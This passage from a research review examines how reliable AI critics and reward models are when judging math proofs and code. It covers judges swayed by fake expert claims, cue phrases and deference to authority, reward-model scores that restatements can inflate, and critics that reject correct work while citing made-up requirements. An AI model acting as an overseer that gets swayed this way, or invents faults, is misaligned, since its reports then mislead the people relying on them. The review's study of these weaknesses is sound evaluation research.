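An initial experiment on history questions, using only the phrase "let me think", gave equally mixed results. The phrase lowered the score of OpenAI's o1-mini by ten points and o1's by six, but raised DeepSeek-R1's by four. With 100 questions per model, some of this variation is certainly due to chance.

#### Fake arguments

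The other cues are longer texts in favour of the wrong option, which the prompt adds after both options. Each text is a vague sentence such as "Many experts agree", a short multi-step argument, or an account of someone first choosing the right answer and then changing their mind. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 wrote these texts.

In chemistry, the fake arguments reduced accuracy far more than the short phrases, which Wang and colleagues describe as the most harmful cues. With fake arguments, ordinary models scored between 39% and 43%, which is below chance, and reasoning models scored between 55% and 59%. Both groups had scored in the high seventies without a cue, although that test always put the wrong option second and this one varied its position. GPT-5 scored 94% in chemistry after "let me think" but only 58% after a single vague sentence in favour of the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored between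 80% and 84% with all three kinds of fake argument, so high general ability doesn't guarantee resistance to them.

The vague sentence about experts did about as much harm as the multi-step argument, and more on the Truthy pairs. This suggests that the claimed consensus influenced the models more than bad logic confused them. It also makes the result weaker evidence about critics, because the sentence belongs to neither option and a judge may treat it as information from whoever wrote the prompt. When a solution calls its own step obvious, the claim clearly comes from the author whose work the critic is checking.

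Wang and colleagues' explanation of why the short phrases work is less convincing. They compared written reasoning with and without a cue and argue that a phrase such as "wait" makes a reasoning model express less doubt and more confidence, even as its answer becomes wrong. But in their printed examples for "wait" and "let me think", the model still reaches the correct conclusion with the cue. The examples may illustrate a change in tone, but they don't show how the cue leads to a wrong answer.

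The follow-up study also tested prompts as remedies. An instruction to reflect raised the reasoning models' accuracy in chemistry by 4 to 10 points when the cue was a short phrase. On the Truthy pairs, it lowered their average accuracy by as much as 8 points, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that self-reflection can make reasoning models worse. But the whole drop comes from o1-mini, whose accuracy fell from 99% to 20%. The other nine reasoning models stayed level on average. Neither study trained a model to resist misleading cues.

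### Wrong formal proofs with comments or extra length

When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean 4, a program can check every step, which leaves no doubt about whether the proof is correct. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues used this to build the test in *FormalRewardBench* (2026). Each of its 250 pairs contains a correct and an incorrect proof of the same competition-level theorem, and the judge has to say which is better without running the checker.

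They made incorrect proofs in five ways, with 50 pairs for each. Two of these concern presentation. For one set, they took failed proofs from two families of theorem-proving models and had Claude Opus 4.5 add comments explaining the reasoning as if it were sound. For another, they had the same model write long, elaborate proofs with many intermediate steps, and kept proofs that Lean rejected. Two further sets have no such decoration: one makes a single tiny change to a correct proof, and the other contains mistakes typical of theorem-proving models. (The fifth set offers Python code in place of a proof, which tests whether the judge notices the wrong language.)

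A judge earns credit for a pair only if it chooses the correct proof in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first proof would score zero.

| Judge | Tiny change | Typical mistake | Added comments | Elaborate length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 42% | 32% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 46% | 40% | 36% |
| Selene-1-70B | 44% | 18% | 44% | 20% |
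| LMUnit-72B | 32% | 12% | 24% | 22% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 28% | 12% | 34% | 2% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 16% | 8% | 40% | 0% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 22% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 32% | 14% | 44% | 4% |

Neither comments nor length made errors harder to catch for the three leading models as a group. They averaged 41% on proofs with comments and 46% on long proofs, compared with 38% on tiny changes and 46% on typical mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the long proofs, but it had also written them.

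The five smaller models trained specifically as judges, from Selene to Skywork in the table, averaged 11% on both the long pairs and the typical mistakes. CompassJudger and RISE-Judge got almost none of the long pairs right. Ulusan and colleagues attribute the poor results on long pairs to elaborate structure that hides the flaw, but the equal averages suggest that the extra length may matter little. Claude wrote a new proof from the theorem alone for both sets, and the kind of error this produces may be what makes both difficult.

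Ulusan and colleagues didn't show judges the same incorrect proofs without the comments, so the scores don't show whether the comments misled them. That comparison would be an unusually clean version of the ideal test, because Lean ignores comments and deleting them leaves the same proof with the same error.

A comment can even help the critic. In one of the paper's illustrations, a proof that $n \cdot 0 = 0$ first swaps the factors. The comment correctly describes the next step as applying the rule for zero times a number, but the code applies the rule for a number times zero, which doesn't fit. A judge that compares the two has a clue that the bare proof would not provide.

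### Rewording and corrupted reasoning

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) compared two process reward models, in part by testing edits that change only the prose. GPT-4o rewrote solutions in four ways: rephrasing, adding words, removing words and reordering the sentences within a step. None of these edits changed either model's average score by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

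They also corrupted solutions by pairing them with another question, changing the numbers in the question, deleting the question or inserting a false assumption. These changes lowered the average score by 0.07 to 0.85, depending on the change and the model, and some corrupted solutions kept nearly their full score. The paper's text and tables conflict on which model missed which corruption, so it is only safe to report that the models caught them inconsistently.

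These were small scoring models with seven billion parameters, not critics that reason at length. The harmless edits were also neutral in tone, and in no version were the steps described as obvious or certain. Still, smooth prose probably doesn't explain most of what these two models missed, since making the prose plainer or wordier hardly affected them. Some small penalties may even have been fair. In one printed example, the inserted sentence adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20. Most of the solution is still correct if no later step relies on that assumption.

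### When a justification helps the reader

A solution's explanation can deceive a reader, but it also lets the reader find the error. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well justifications help readers separate right answers from wrong ones.

Their raters were three fairly small models: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each first judged an answer without a justification, after a short spell of reasoning, and then judged it with the justification but without reasoning. The first verdict divides the answers into four groups: right answers that the rater accepted or rejected, and wrong answers that it accepted or rejected. The measure is the rater's average accuracy in these groups once it has the justification,

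$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{TP}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}}\right),$$

where TP and FN stand for right answers first accepted and first rejected, and FP and TN for wrong answers first accepted and first rejected. Equal weights prevent a rater from scoring well by trusting a model that is usually right. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

Changing the style of a justification did little to improve readers' verdicts. Zhu and colleagues rewrote solutions from three small models as numbered steps, in a more formal style or in simpler language. On grade-school word problems, every rewrite made verdicts slightly worse, by 0.015 to 0.080, and on competition problems the effect ranged from −0.017 to +0.030. Adding uncertain language to the least confident answers usually gained less than 0.02. Making every answer sound uncertain worked about as well, because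 the models' confidence was a poor guide to which of their answers were wrong.

New information helped more reliably. When another model compared a solution with alternative attempts and wrote any disagreements into the justification, the measure rose by 0.024 to 0.083 on both mathematics sets for all three models.

One result does suggest that training can make errors more convincing. Zhu and colleagues compared stages of training of an open model, Tulu 3.1, on the word problems. Raters at first accepted some wrong answers. When they saw the justification, they corrected 72% of these mistakes if the model had only learned from example answers, and 60% if it had also been trained on which answers people prefer. Zhu and colleagues suspect that preference training made all of the model's writing more fluent, which removed cues to its errors. The errors themselves may also have changed, since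 better models tend to make errors that are harder to spot in any style. The small effects of direct rewriting favour this second explanation, although rewriting an answer for clarity may not produce the one people would prefer.

On a sample of 40 competition problems, the justifications helped the model raters overall. With brief reasoning allowed in both cases, they judged 85.0% of answers correctly without a justification and 90.8% with one, while 19 students did no better with justifications. By contrast, the multimodal judges rejected fewer wrong answers when an explanation came with them. Explanations in mathematics usually contain steps that a reader can recompute, so perhaps they are less likely to make a wrong answer convincing just by sounding plausible.

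### Longer deliberation and bias

It would be convenient if a critic could resist misleading wording simply by thinking for longer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested a related idea with seven models and 30 short decision scenarios. Each scenario has a neutral version and one with an irrelevant influence, such as a number that might anchor an estimate. The model picks an option from an ordered scale, and the bias score is

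$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1},$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average choices with and without the influence, $n$ is the number of options, and $k$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction typical of people. The size of $s$, ignoring its sign, measures how much an irrelevant detail matters.

Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. Their bias scores were 0.031 larger on average, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so the difference could easily be zero. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer.

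Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 thinking tokens, but Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 at that setting and GPT-5.1 only 118, so the test covered only a modest amount of thinking. The scenarios also asked for managerial judgements, where a model can't calculate the right answer and compare it with what the prompt suggests. DeepSeek-R1 resisted false experts in mathematics, which suggests that being able to calculate the answer makes a big difference. The finding is therefore a reason not to assume that deliberation removes bias, but it doesn't measure how critics check proofs.

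A specific instruction looked more promising than extra thinking. When Kraishan told the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering, the anchoring effect shrank in all five scenarios that used this instruction. With so few scenarios, the result narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.057$), but it fits the earlier evidence that more reasoning helps mainly when it leads a model to do something new.

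Models acting as judges can also put in extra effort and still reach the wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) showed agents working as judges an authority's opinion or an earlier verdict. The leading models put in more effort in response but still deferred to that opinion or verdict. Even a hedged remark with no authority behind it overturned about 10% of previously correct verdicts.

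## False alarms on correct but unusual steps

A critic can also reject a correct step, and this risk is greatest when the step is unexpected. The earlier equation $x(x-5)=2x$ illustrates four ways this happens.

| What is unusual | A correct step |
|---|---|
| Different method | The equation becomes $x^2-7x=0$. Its roots add up to 7 and multiply to 0, so they are 0 and 7 |
| Skipped routine detail | The solution goes straight from the equation to "$x=0$ or $x=7$" |
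| Unstated convention | Asked for natural numbers, the solution gives 0 and 7, counting 0 as natural without saying so |
| Redundancy or unusual order | The solution checks that 0 and 7 work, restates the equation, and only then shows that nothing else does |

Skipped details are hard to judge because a harmless omission can look like a damaging one. When Park and colleagues told their model to look for missing premises, for example, it rejected half of the error-free reasoning chains.

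Kong and colleagues sort the valid proofs that critics rejected into two groups, which roughly match skipped details and unstated conventions. In one example, a critic rejected a stability argument because it used a standard linear approximation without deriving it again. In another, a critic expected a proof to build the Borel sets, a standard family of sets of real numbers, from open intervals, and rejected a proof that used closed ones. Either choice works, because each kind of interval can be made from the other:

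$$[a,b]=\bigcap_{n\ge 1}\left(a-\tfrac1n,\;b+\tfrac1n\right),\qquad (a,b)=\bigcup_{n\ge 1}\left[a+\tfrac1n,\;b-\tfrac1n\right].$$

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for research in economic theory, reports similar false alarms from a model that checked proofs. The model flagged mismatched conventions and a lack of generality that the result didn't need. The account covers one researcher's experience and doesn't count the false alarms, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to benchmarks.

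### How small rates add up

Suppose a critic wrongly flags each correct step with probability $f$, independently of the other steps. It then rejects a sound solution of $n$ steps with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. A false alarm rate of 2% per step sounds low, but for a 20-step solution it gives

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 0.33,$$

so the critic rejects a third of sound solutions. For a 100-step proof, the figure is 87%. To reject only one sound 20-step solution in ten, the critic would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per step.

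False alarms within a solution probably aren't independent, because a critic that doesn't know a convention may object every time a proof relies on it. If a critic wrongly flags an average of 2% of correct steps, it could reject between 2% and 40% of correct 20-step solutions. The share is 2% if the critic flags every step of a few solutions and none of the rest, and 40% if no solution gets more than one false alarm.

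When false alarms cluster in a few solutions, the critic rejects fewer correct solutions than if the same alarms were spread evenly, but the rejections are less evenly distributed across methods. Suppose a tenth of correct solutions use an unfamiliar method, and the critic flags 20% of the steps in those solutions and none in the others. It then flags 2% of steps on average and rejects only about 10% of correct solutions, but these include nearly every solution that uses the unfamiliar method.

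### Research-level proofs

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested critics on 21 model-written proofs for problems from First Proof, a public challenge in research mathematics. Eleven proofs, nine from the AI research agent Aletheia and two from OpenAI, were valid, allowing for minor, easily fixed omissions. The other ten contained a fatal error or gap.

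Sun compared four set-ups, all based on GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting. One asked the model about the whole proof, and the other three used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The table gives averages over three runs. Sun counted a flawed proof as caught only if the critic also identified a step that was actually wrong.

| Set-up | Valid proofs rejected, of 11 | Flawed proofs missed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
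| One prompt for the whole proof | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Codex, whole proof, told to be strict | 3.67 | 2 |
| Codex, one small step at a time | 2 | 1 |
| Sun's agent | 3 | 0 |

The ordinary critics complained about gaps that didn't exist and about standard notation that the proofs hadn't explained. Sun designed the agent to avoid both missed errors and pedantic objections. It splits the proof into steps and tries to write out each one in more detail. It sorts what a step relies on into statements from the proof itself ($\Gamma$), results from the literature ($\Sigma$) and routine background ($\mathcal{T}$). A step with conclusion $a$ is valid if

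$$\Gamma\cup\Sigma\vdash_{\mathcal{T}} a,$$

which means that $a$ follows from the first two groups with the help of the third.

Each step starts as open. The agent can mark it as verified only if every outside result the step uses has a proof or a precise source. It can mark the step as flawed only if it can name a specific problem, such as a false statement, an invalid inference or a misapplied theorem. In response to another prompt, the agent then checks whether this objection shows that the step is wrong as written or merely concerns wording. If the objection fails, the step becomes open again.

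The agent passed 8 of the 11 valid proofs and caught all 10 flawed ones. It did better than the single prompt only because it caught more flawed proofs, and it rejected slightly more valid ones than the single prompt did. The version that read one small step at a time had the same overall accuracy as the agent and the fewest false alarms. Both used the same confirmation stage, so comparing them doesn't show how much confirming each flaw helps.

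One of the valid proofs, labelled 7B, concerns a subgroup of a semisimple Lie group, a type of continuous symmetry group. Researchers in this field conventionally assume that such groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them faithfully, but the general definition doesn't require this. The agent wouldn't assume linearity and did not verify the proof in any of the three runs. When Sun supplied the assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the agent verified the proof.

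During that later test, the agent marked a step as flawed because its series expansion differed from one the agent had found online. The confirmation stage overruled this, since a different way of writing the series doesn't make the proof's version wrong. In a logged run on the same proof, the agent also claimed that a published theorem contradicted one of the steps, but withdrew the claim after rereading the source and finding that the theorem concerned a different construction.

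When the agent withdraws an objection, the step becomes open again, not accepted. The agent rejects the whole proof if it makes no progress in five consecutive attempts, so it can reject a valid proof just because it can't fill in a detail or find a source.

At least one objection with a bad reason also passed confirmation. In a separate test on a flawed proof, the agent objected to a step because it contradicted the proof's earlier assumptions. The step did contain an error, but it was part of a proof by contradiction, where a contradiction is the goal.

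Eleven valid proofs are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably. Three rejections out of eleven are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 61%, and two of the three rejected proofs solve the same problem. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. The challenge and its solutions were public, so Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from them. That is plausible, but it is also possible that a different model with a good prompt would do as well as the agent.

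### When a literal reading and a convention disagree

The agent's other two false alarms, on proofs 10A and 10B, raise the question of what counts as a false alarm. Both concern a symmetric matrix $K$ that the problem describes as positive semi-definite, meaning that $v^{\top}Kv\ge 0$ for every vector $v$. This condition rules out negative entries on the diagonal but allows zeros, as in

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

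The proofs involve inverting entries one by one, which fails if a diagonal entry is zero. The agent therefore called them flawed.

Experts had passed both proofs because they took it for granted that the diagonal entries were positive. The matrix comes from a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how similar two points are, and its diagonal entries have the form

$$k(t,t)=\lVert k(t,\cdot)\rVert^2 .$$

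This is zero only if every function in the space associated with the kernel is zero at $t$. That doesn't happen with common kernels such as the Gaussian, for which $k(t,t)=1$ everywhere.

The agent is right if the stated condition is read literally, because the condition allows a zero and the step fails if there is one. Specialists would read the condition as ruling out the zero, which makes the step correct. Sun calls the agent's rejections pedantic but also says they expose ambiguities in the experts' labels.

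It seems fairest to call the verdict a false alarm, but not the observation behind it. One added assumption repairs the proof, and the benchmark's definition of a valid proof allows such minor repairs, so rejecting the whole proof is too severe. But counting the observation as a mistake would reward critics for ignoring an assumption that a reader from another field would need. A better report would accept the proof on condition that the diagonal is positive, but a choice between "valid" and "flawed" doesn't allow this.

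### Added restatements and reordered steps

Redundancy and order are easier to test, because a program can change them without changing the mathematics. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) made three such changes to solutions of mathematics problems. They added steps that restated or rechecked earlier ones, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, and inserted confident phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

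The study tested five process reward models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to act as a critic. The final set contained 4,687 solutions. For each model, the study measured the correlation between its scores and whether the solutions were correct, then how much that correlation fell after each change.

| Model | Correlation before | Fall, restatements | Fall, reordering | Fall, confident phrases |
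|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Llama critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Restatements and reordering made the scores of four reward models noticeably less informative, while confident phrases made little difference. (RLHFlow's scores carried little information to begin with.) The Llama critic barely changed, so these results are not evidence that critics that write out a judgement are as sensitive to layout as models that score steps. But the Llama critic was a small model without special reasoning training.

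Restatements can move a score in either direction. If a model averages its step scores, adding $m$ restatements to a solution of $k$ steps changes the average by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r\right),$$

where $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ is the average score of the restatements and $\bar r$ that of the original steps. Ten steps averaging 0.9 and five restatements averaging 0.75 give a new average of 0.85, a drop of 0.05. If the restatements score higher than the original steps, the average rises. With Qwen's reward model, 47.6% of solutions gained more than a tenth of their original score. Math-Shepherd's average score fell by 0.027. A system that takes the lowest step score instead can never gain from an extra step, and may lose.

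These shifts are only indirect evidence about false alarms, because Shihab and colleagues deliberately corrupted about half of the solutions they generated and measured changes in scores, not how many correct solutions fell below a cutoff. Their plot of Math-Shepherd's scores shows that after reordering, the corrupted solutions scored higher while the correct ones scored about the same. For that model, reordering seems more likely to hide errors than to cause false alarms.

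Some of the lost correlation may also reflect real damage to the reasoning. In a sample of 500 changed solutions, annotators judged that reordering had done such damage in 11.3% of the reordered ones, compared with 3.6% for restatements. The researchers removed invalid solutions, but others could remain outside the sample.

*PRMBench* counts redundancy as an error, so comparing false alarm rates across datasets requires checking whether each set of labels does the same.

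### Language models and process reward models

*LSR-Ben*, the science and logic benchmark by Sun and colleagues (a different Sun), contains fully correct solutions as well as flawed ones. The researchers conclude that language models raise more false alarms than process reward models but miss fewer errors.

The table covers the four best models of each type. For flawed solutions, it gives the percentage in which the model flagged a step before the first real error and the percentage in which it went past that error without flagging it. The last column averages the results for fully correct solutions over the nine subjects.

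| Model | Flawed: flagged too early | Flawed: error missed | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.7% | 18.1% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 28.0% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.3% | 24.4% | 13% |
| Kimi K2 | 22.4% | 35.8% | 35% |
| **Language models, average** | **28.6%** | **26.6%** | **27%** |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 34.4% | 41.2% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL | 20.4% | 58.5% | 33% |
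| VersaPRM | 19.6% | 54.4% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 16.6% | 56.7% | 18% |
| **Process reward models, average** | **22.7%** | **52.7%** | **38%** |

The process reward models clearly missed more errors. The evidence that language models raise more false alarms is weaker. They flagged early more often, but most of that difference comes from GPT-5.5, and the other three average 24.2%. The process reward models, however, rejected more of the fully correct solutions. Universal-PRM and VersaPRM account for much of this, partly because they give numerical scores and the researchers had to choose a cutoff for each. They chose the cutoff that best balanced the two kinds of mistake on 40 solutions per subject.

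Even a low false-alarm rate per step can lead a critic to reject many correct solutions. GPT-5.5 rejected 31% of the correct solutions, which average about 13 steps. If false alarms were independent, a rate of just under 3% per step would be enough to produce that result.

Unfamiliar material may be a bigger problem for the process reward models than for the language models. On the inductive problems, which ask for the rule behind artificial examples, the four process reward models rejected between 52% and 89% of correct solutions, while the language models rejected between 17% and 28%. Doubtful labels probably don't explain this, because all three annotators agreed on 92% of the inductive solutions, more than in any other subject. Three of the four process reward models had no training on logic problems of this kind, and VersaPRM, which had broader training, rejected the fewest.

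The language models ran with extended thinking turned off. Turning it on raised GPT-5.5's combined score from 50.1 to 58.9 and Gemini's from 63.8 to 64.4. That score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, so it doesn't show whether thinking reduced false alarms.

### Rejected correct code

False alarms are simple to test for in code because programming benchmarks come with reference solutions. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models task descriptions and correct Python code, and asked whether the code met the requirements. They then asked for an explanation after the verdict as well, and finally also for a corrected version if the verdict was no. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected on two of the paper's three benchmarks.

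| Model and benchmark | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 47.6% | 78.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 36.3% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 40.9% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 33.5% | 35.1% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 22.0% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 43.1% | 33.9% | 44.7% |

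Jin and Chen attribute the increase to overcorrection, meaning that a model asked to explain and repair a fault tends to judge that there is one. This fits GPT-4o well, but the effect on the other two models was much smaller, and asking Claude for an explanation reduced false alarms on MBPP. Mahmud found that hardware critics rejected fewer correct modules when they reasoned before the verdict. The two results are compatible because the models in Jin and Chen's study gave their explanation after the verdict, so it couldn't inform it.

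When models were asked to describe what the task required, describe what the code did, and then compare the two, GPT-4o's false alarm rate on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to 14.6%, but Gemini's on MBPP rose from 33.5% to 37.5%. Every program in these tests was supposed to be correct, so a model that accepted everything would get a perfect score. GPT-4o's lower rate could therefore mean better judgement or just more leniency.

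Some of the rejected programs may actually have been wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites a finding that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are incorrect. That could explain a noticeable part of Claude's 22% rejection rate, but very little of GPT-4o's 89%. Both are also older models without special reasoning training, so their rates are mainly of historical interest.

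The reasons behind false alarms may persist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on both correct and buggy code and found that when they rejected correct code, they often confidently cited made-up constraints or unlikely failures. Mahmud's hardware critics also made up requirements. A different prompt may affect false alarms by changing what the model considers correct, without improving its reasoning.

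### Evidence that critics accept too much

Other results suggest that critics more often accept flawed solutions than reject correct ones. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, gpt-oss-120b made 13 errors on 200 competition solutions. Ten were wrong acceptances, many of them the missed gaps described earlier.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5.4 and settled the models' disagreements by hand. If both models wrongly rejected an unusual proof, that would not count as an error. False alarm rates also differ between critics. In Kong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 rejected valid proofs about seven times as often as gpt-oss-120b did.

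*Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models as critics of solutions written by 15 models. In nearly every pairing, the critic accepted most of the correct solutions, and it accepted a larger share when a stronger model had written them. Stronger models may write clearer explanations or use methods more familiar to the critics. False alarms seem less common on polished solutions to ordinary problems than on Sun's research-level proofs.

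Critics seem to raise many more false alarms on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi report that one critic working without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. A critic that can't solve a problem itself may have trouble recognising a valid solution. In their survey, a response usually counts as correct if its final answer is right, so some of the rejected responses may have reached that answer through faulty reasoning.

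Many other false alarm rates in the survey apply only to final answers. On one set of competition problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Four configurations of common answer checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers mathematically identical to the reference. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The checker had rejected these mostly because the answers differed in language, format or notation.

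Checkers that never read the reasoning can fail to recognise that 1/2 equals 0.5. Their false alarms are a serious problem for anyone who uses them to train models, but they don't show how often a critic rejects an unusual step. A language model acting as judge would rarely miss that 1/2 equals 0.5, and Gupta and Joshi find that such judges mostly err by accepting too much.

On test sets with planted errors, one mathematics reward model accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

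### The missing test of different methods

Very few studies test critics on different solution methods, and there seem to be no controlled experiments. Such an experiment would compare how often a critic rejects each of two correct solutions to the same problem, one using a standard method and the other an unusual one. Most of the evidence above concerns conventions, layout or difficulty.

Planted-error benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring false alarms on correct but unusual steps. A researcher who plants an error by editing a reference solution keeps its method, so most of the solutions the critic checks use standard approaches. A critic could score well on such a benchmark by treating any departure from the usual method as a likely error, and its score would not reveal this.

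Unusual methods are common in models' solutions. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* grouped solutions by technique and found that 24% of correct model-written solutions matched none of the human solutions collected for the same problem. For GPT-5.4's geometry solutions, the share was 47.3%. Models often used coordinates, complex numbers or trigonometry where people had used other arguments. The human collection was incomplete, so these methods aren't necessarily new, but many would differ from the solution a critic expects.

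The true share could be higher than 24%, because the researchers counted a solution as correct only if gpt-oss-120b accepted it. Any unusual solution that the model wrongly rejected was left out of the comparison.

The same study contains most of what a direct test would need. Models in the study solve 237 problems using requested techniques, 445 in total. Experts could confirm that a standard and an unusual solution to the same problem were both correct, and critics could then judge both without knowing which was which. The two solutions should be about equally long and detailed, because a solution with twice as many steps gives the critic twice as many chances to raise a false alarm.

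## Ways to make critics more reliable

A fix for missed errors is an improvement only if it helps the critic tell sound steps from wrong ones, rather than just making it stricter, so judging a fix requires looking at both misses and false alarms. In Mahmud's hardware review, asking for the reason before the verdict helped the critic make this distinction.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested a prompt that demands a strict step-by-step check. It brought the miss rate on Olympiad-level proofs close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on flawed proofs, fell by 27 points. Training can also change how strict a critic is. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And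 Selection* (2025) found that reinforcement learning greatly improved a model's scores as a proof grader, but suggests that the model mostly became better calibrated and better at spotting the style of bad proofs, not better at mathematics.

The effect of reading a solution several times depends on the rule for combining the readings. Suppose a critic catches half of all errors and rejects 10% of sound solutions in a single reading, and that it reads each solution four times, with independent results. If one objection is enough to reject, the four readings together catch $1-0.5^4\approx 94\%$ of the errors and reject $1-0.9^4\approx 34\%$ of the sound solutions.

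| Rule for rejecting | Errors caught | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 50% | 10% |
| Any objection in four readings | 94% | 34% |
| At least two objections | 69% | 5% |
| At least three objections | 31% | 0.4% |

Rejecting a solution if the critic objects in any of several readings catches nearly all flawed solutions, but it makes each rejection weaker evidence of a flaw. A single reading leads to rejection five times as often for flawed solutions as for sound ones, compared with less than three times as often under this rule. Requiring two objections catches more flawed solutions than a single reading does, and makes each rejection stronger evidence of a flaw.

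### Why repeated readings gain less in practice

Readings by the same model tend to miss the same errors. In the extreme case, a critic always catches the easy half of the errors and never catches the other half. Four readings together then catch the same 50% as one reading. If the false alarms fall at random, pooling the readings only adds false alarms.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, November 2026) measured both effects on code, where hidden tests can settle whether a program is correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions. Dong compared 110 defective programs, which passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, with 150 correct programs. The critic, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, saw the specification, the visible tests and the program. It rejected a program if, on any reading, it found a fault serious enough to block the program.

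One reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings caught 30.0% but also rejected 16.0% of the correct programs. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defect, eight would have caught about 60%. Pooling twenty readings from three model families raised detection to 48.2% and false alarms to 36.0%.

The benefit of repeated readings also depends on how much they vary. Dong ran another critic at temperature zero, and its verdict changed between readings on only 3 of the 110 defective programs. Eight such readings use eight times as much compute as one and add almost no information.

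On scientific code, pooling eight readings made the critic worse at separating defective programs from correct ones, at least by the simple difference in rejection rates. With one reading, the critic rejected 61.7% of defective programs and 19.8% of correct ones, a gap of 42 percentage points. With eight, it rejected 72.8% and 36.0%, a gap of 37 points.

Changing the task description helped more. Dong's original description opened with the whole research problem, and the critic sometimes objected that a program written for one step didn't solve all of it. When the description named the step as the thing to be delivered, false alarms over eight readings fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, while detection fell from 87.7% to 72.8%. On the general code, Dong added a sentence telling the critic to look beyond the visible tests. This raised detection by 30.9 points and false alarms by 20.7, so much of its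 effect was to make the critic stricter. With four readings each, the newer model GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 points more of the general-code defects than Terra, while rejecting about the same share of correct programs.

Some of the remaining misses may be due to specifications that leave out a requirement, which more readings can't reveal. The first three model families missed 57 of the 110 defects in every reading. Two model raters judged that in 44 of these, the specification didn't settle what the program should do. That count is only a rough guide, because one of the raters was the agent that had run the experiments.

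### One objection or several

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reject a proof as soon as any reading finds an error. In their best version, the critic reads the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, for at most seven checks in total. A proof that fails one round skips the rest, which saves money on checking proofs with obvious errors.

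With GPT-5-mini as the critic on 1,000 graded Olympiad proofs, false alarms rose from 8.3% to 15.0%. The miss rate fell to 18.4% from about 34%, a figure inferred from the combined score for a single reading. Majority voting barely helped, since it discards any error found in only one or two readings.

Huang and colleagues then read a sample of the objections to proofs that the benchmark labels correct.

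| Critic | Critical error | Minor flaw | No real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

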